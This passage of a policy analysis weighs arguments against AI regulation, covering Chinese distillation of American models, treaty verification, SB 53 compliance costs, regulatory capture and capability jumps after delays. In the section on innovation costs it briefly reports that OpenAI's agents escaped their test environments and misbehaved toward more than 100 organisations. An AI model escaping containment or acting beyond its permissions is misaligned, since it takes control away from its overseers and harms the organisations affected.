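That calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. The dispute over distillation is about whether it does. In distillation, a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

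The White House and the three leading American laboratories have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a massive scale. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. The two practices are not quite equivalent, because Chinese companies published those models for others to use, while the American laboratories' terms of service forbid rivals from distilling their models.

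Nobody has settled how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that distillation replaces only part of the training process. The rest takes computing power, and the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

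The China argument is much weaker if Washington is right that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models. They would have less to copy if American companies stopped improving those models, so an American slowdown would slow China too. China might still draw level, because copying an existing model is easier than inventing a new one, but to overtake, its developers would have to do work they can't copy.

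The channels were also narrowing by the end of 2026. Parekh described steps that Washington and the laboratories took in November against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. It is too early to say how well those steps worked.

### Would verification answer the objection?

The objection does not apply to a slowdown that begins only when China accepts the same limits and inspectors can confirm that it is keeping to them, because China would give up whatever America did. Such a slowdown would depend on whether anyone can do the checking.

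Cottier and Bye made a rough estimate of the computing capacity at Horinger. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs and used the heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers drew. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were in the buildings. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, an almost fourfold range.

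A large data centre is therefore hard to hide, but a satellite can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. A treaty that limited training would need inspectors inside the buildings, or some reliable way to monitor the chips. The allegation about Thailand shows that the treaty would also have to cover computing power that companies rent abroad.

Another weakness of a conditional slowdown is that China can prevent it by refusing. If the danger is as great as Amodei says, a Chinese refusal would be a poor reason to give up on slowing down. Parrack argues that America could slow down anyway without falling behind. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese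 pace with under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety work or for customers. He also thinks a slower pace would give laboratories time to protect their models from spies, whose thefts could otherwise erase a lead overnight.

Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and he lists their failure among the objections. He also assumes that slowing down is good for safety. But his argument is a serious reply to an editorial that treats a seven-month lead as America's entire advantage.

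None of this has much bearing on safety laws. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents do not take seven months, and companies can do both while they train the next model.

### Safety laws slow innovation

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument against SB 1047 in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, warning that the bill would make technology "advance at the pace of bureaucracy". It was describing an early version that included a new state agency. The final amendments removed the agency, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Engineers have less time to invent things when they have to write compliance reports, and lawyers who fear a lawsuit will advise against a release. The harm from these delays can go unnoticed, because patients won't know that a delayed medical tool would have helped them.

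The cost argument holds up only if compliance is expensive for the companies a law covers and the expense changes what they build. If the complaint is about a patchwork of state laws, those laws must also differ in ways that multiply the work of complying.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, has provided a first test of these arguments. Investment continued under the law. Brookings reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, and by October the plans Fortune reported for the four companies added up to about $740 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept producing stronger models after the law took effect, including Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

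This rules out the most dramatic predictions but can't show that SB 53 cost nothing. A modest burden could go unnoticed during a boom, and most of that money is spent on chips and buildings, which the law does not regulate. The test is also weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and much larger penalties.

The delays that did occur were caused by government action outside any safety law and by OpenAI's own safety failures. Export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that set OpenAI back weeks to months after its agents escaped from their test environments. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Rules that prevented some of those failures might even save time, though nobody has shown that SB 53 did so.

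It is unclear how much companies have spent on complying with SB 53. If compliance took, for example, 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the annual bill would be $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company under the law's main duties and 0.02% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even a bill several times larger would be unlikely to change what the biggest laboratories build.

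O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. However, different disclosure rules in Colorado and Utah forced companies to run separate compliance processes, which burdens a start-up more than a large company. The paper dates from June 2025, before California and New York enacted their frontier laws. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027, so the two laws could not have clashed in practice during 2026.

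Differing definitions could still create a real conflict between state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list awkward questions about what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing a developer uses to generate training data with another model, or the computing spent on a run that fails halfway and is restarted. Two states with the same numerical threshold could answer these questions differently, so that a model was covered in one and exempt in the other. A shared definition would prevent this, and states could adopt one without a moratorium on state AI laws.

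### Regulation protects incumbents

In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 guest op-ed in the Washington Examiner, the technology adviser Eric Miller compared Amodei's proposals to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reached the market. He argued that Anthropic can pay for independent tests and a compliance department, but a ten-person start-up can't. On this view, a rule can leave customers with three suppliers even if its proponents are sincere about its purpose.

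The economic argument is sound where a rule has a large fixed cost and applies to newcomers. The further charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals much better than others.

The charge about incumbents fits approval before release fairly well. Altman suggested a licensing agency in 2023, and by July 2026 the heads of all three leading laboratories had published plans for outside control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from the start to block releases. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies and enforce compliance through access to models and markets. Axios noted that the three men's companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed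 for such a process.

The charge that safety laws protect incumbents fits poorly with how those companies acted. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, like Google, merely refrained from opposing SB 53. On preemption, O'Donoghue wrote that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google were lobbying for the laxest rules possible or none at all, and that big technology companies were advocating the moratorium on state laws. It would be odd for so many incumbents to want state laws blocked if those laws protected them.

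Open-weight models are a further test, because they let a small company start from a strong model without paying to train one. In July, 25 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on these models. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei wrote that it had never sought a ban. Miller is right that a power to block models could seriously harm open developers. But most of the large incumbents publicly opposed early restrictions on a source of competition.

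The design of a law matters more than who praises it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies by their size, for instance by their annual spending on AI research, a test that would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use revenue for a similar purpose. Neither law's main duties apply to a ten-person start-up with little revenue, so these laws can hardly raise its cost of entry. Spending would be the better measure in one respect, because a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no customers would escape a revenue test.

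Even if a law exempts small firms, large companies can still capture it by persuading legislators to require only what those companies already do. Much of SB 53 does codify existing practice. This kind of capture would make a law too weak, which is a reason to strengthen it rather than to fear for start-ups.

### Delay stores up a dangerous jump

The Economist's July objection starts from the idea that people adapt to AI through gradual exposure. Banks learn to stop AI-assisted fraud by encountering small amounts of it, and software companies learn what a hacking model can do by using one. Officials who hold models back prevent this gradual learning, but people face a sudden jump in capabilities only if the withheld models accumulate and come out together.

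Nobody has measured the danger of such a jump, but its size can be estimated. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was eight points on its capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which implies progress of roughly two points a month. At that rate, a 30-day review would lead to a jump of two points and a 90-day review to one of six. Withholding everything for a year would lead to a jump of 24 points, three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These estimates assume steady progress, so they would be too low if AI research is speeding up.

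Rivals also limit how long a block can work. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, in which recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. So an ability that one company withholds may be available for anyone to download after about half a year.

Mythos suggests that a delay can be useful in the meantime. Selected companies had it from April, and in late July the best open-weight model still could not carry out the most serious attacks in the browser test. Defenders had at least three months. Whether they used them is a question that better evidence could answer:

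- How many of the flaws that Mythos found had companies repaired before a comparable model became public?
- Did staged releases lead to fewer or smaller attacks than immediate releases of similar models?
- How far ahead of their public models are the laboratories' internal ones, and does the distance grow during reviews?

The AI labs hold most of the data needed to answer the last question. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could collect and publish that data if their contracts allow it.

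A development pause would stop companies from training new models but not from adding chips. If they spent a year building data centres, the first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. Parrack's version, which caps research but lets companies keep selling AI, has the same weakness, because companies could move chips from serving customers to research when the cap ends. Lifting the limit in steps, rather than all at once on a fixed date, would reduce the jump.

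### A $20 million model under each rule

An imaginary developer earns $50 million a year and has spent $20 million on frontier training, all of it on computing for one training run.

| Rule | Is the developer covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, new model | No | The run cost less than $100 million |
| SB 1047, adapting another company's covered model | Possibly | The run cost more than $10 million, so the amount of computing decides |
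| SB 53 | Not by its main duties | Revenue is below $500 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No | It has not spent $100 million on frontier training |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | Revenue is below $500 million |
| Approval before release | Depends on the threshold | A size test would probably exempt it, but a test of dangerous abilities might not |

The uncertain case under SB 1047 depends on the price of computing. The bill counted an adaptation only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a developer who spends $20 million gets 2 × 10^25 and is exempt. If the price falls by a third, the same $20 million buys 3 × 10^25, and the developer has to meet the full set of duties, including annual audits. R Street was right that cheaper computing could bring smaller companies under the bill, though in the final version this applied to adaptations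 and not to new models.

Approval before release would cost more. Suppose the tests cost $2 million and take 30 days, and the developer expects the new model to double its revenue. The developer would lose about $4.2 million in sales while it waited, bringing the total cost to $6.2 million, or 12% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the tests alone would cost 0.004% of revenue. These figures illustrate Miller's argument, which is a good one if the licence has no exemption.

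But a small developer's model can still be highly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. If the $20 million model is as good at hacking as o1-mini was at coding for its time, every exemption in the table that spares its developer also leaves the public without that law's protection. Approval based on what a model can do would close that gap, but it would burden the newcomer. A government could pay the $2 million for a small company's tests, but the company would still have to wait a month.

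### Which argument bears on which proposal

The ratings below treat the first three columns as objections to a proposal and the last as a reason to adopt one.

| Argument | Against a development pause | Against licensing | Against safety laws | For a state-law moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint hands the lead to China | Strong if America pauses alone for many months; weak if the pause is short or depends on verification | Weak for reviews of a few weeks; stronger for long ones | Weak | Weak |
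| Rules slow innovation | Strong, although slowing down is the aim | Moderate, and greater for small firms | Weak for SB 53; untested for SB 1047 | Weak for frontier laws; moderate for broad laws such as Colorado's |
| Regulation protects incumbents | Weak if only the largest developers pause | Strong unless small firms get an exemption or help with costs | Weak where small firms are exempt | Weak, since several incumbents wanted the moratorium |
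| Delay stores up a jump | Moderate, because chips accumulate | Weak for a month's review; strong for a long block | None, unless the law delays releases | None |
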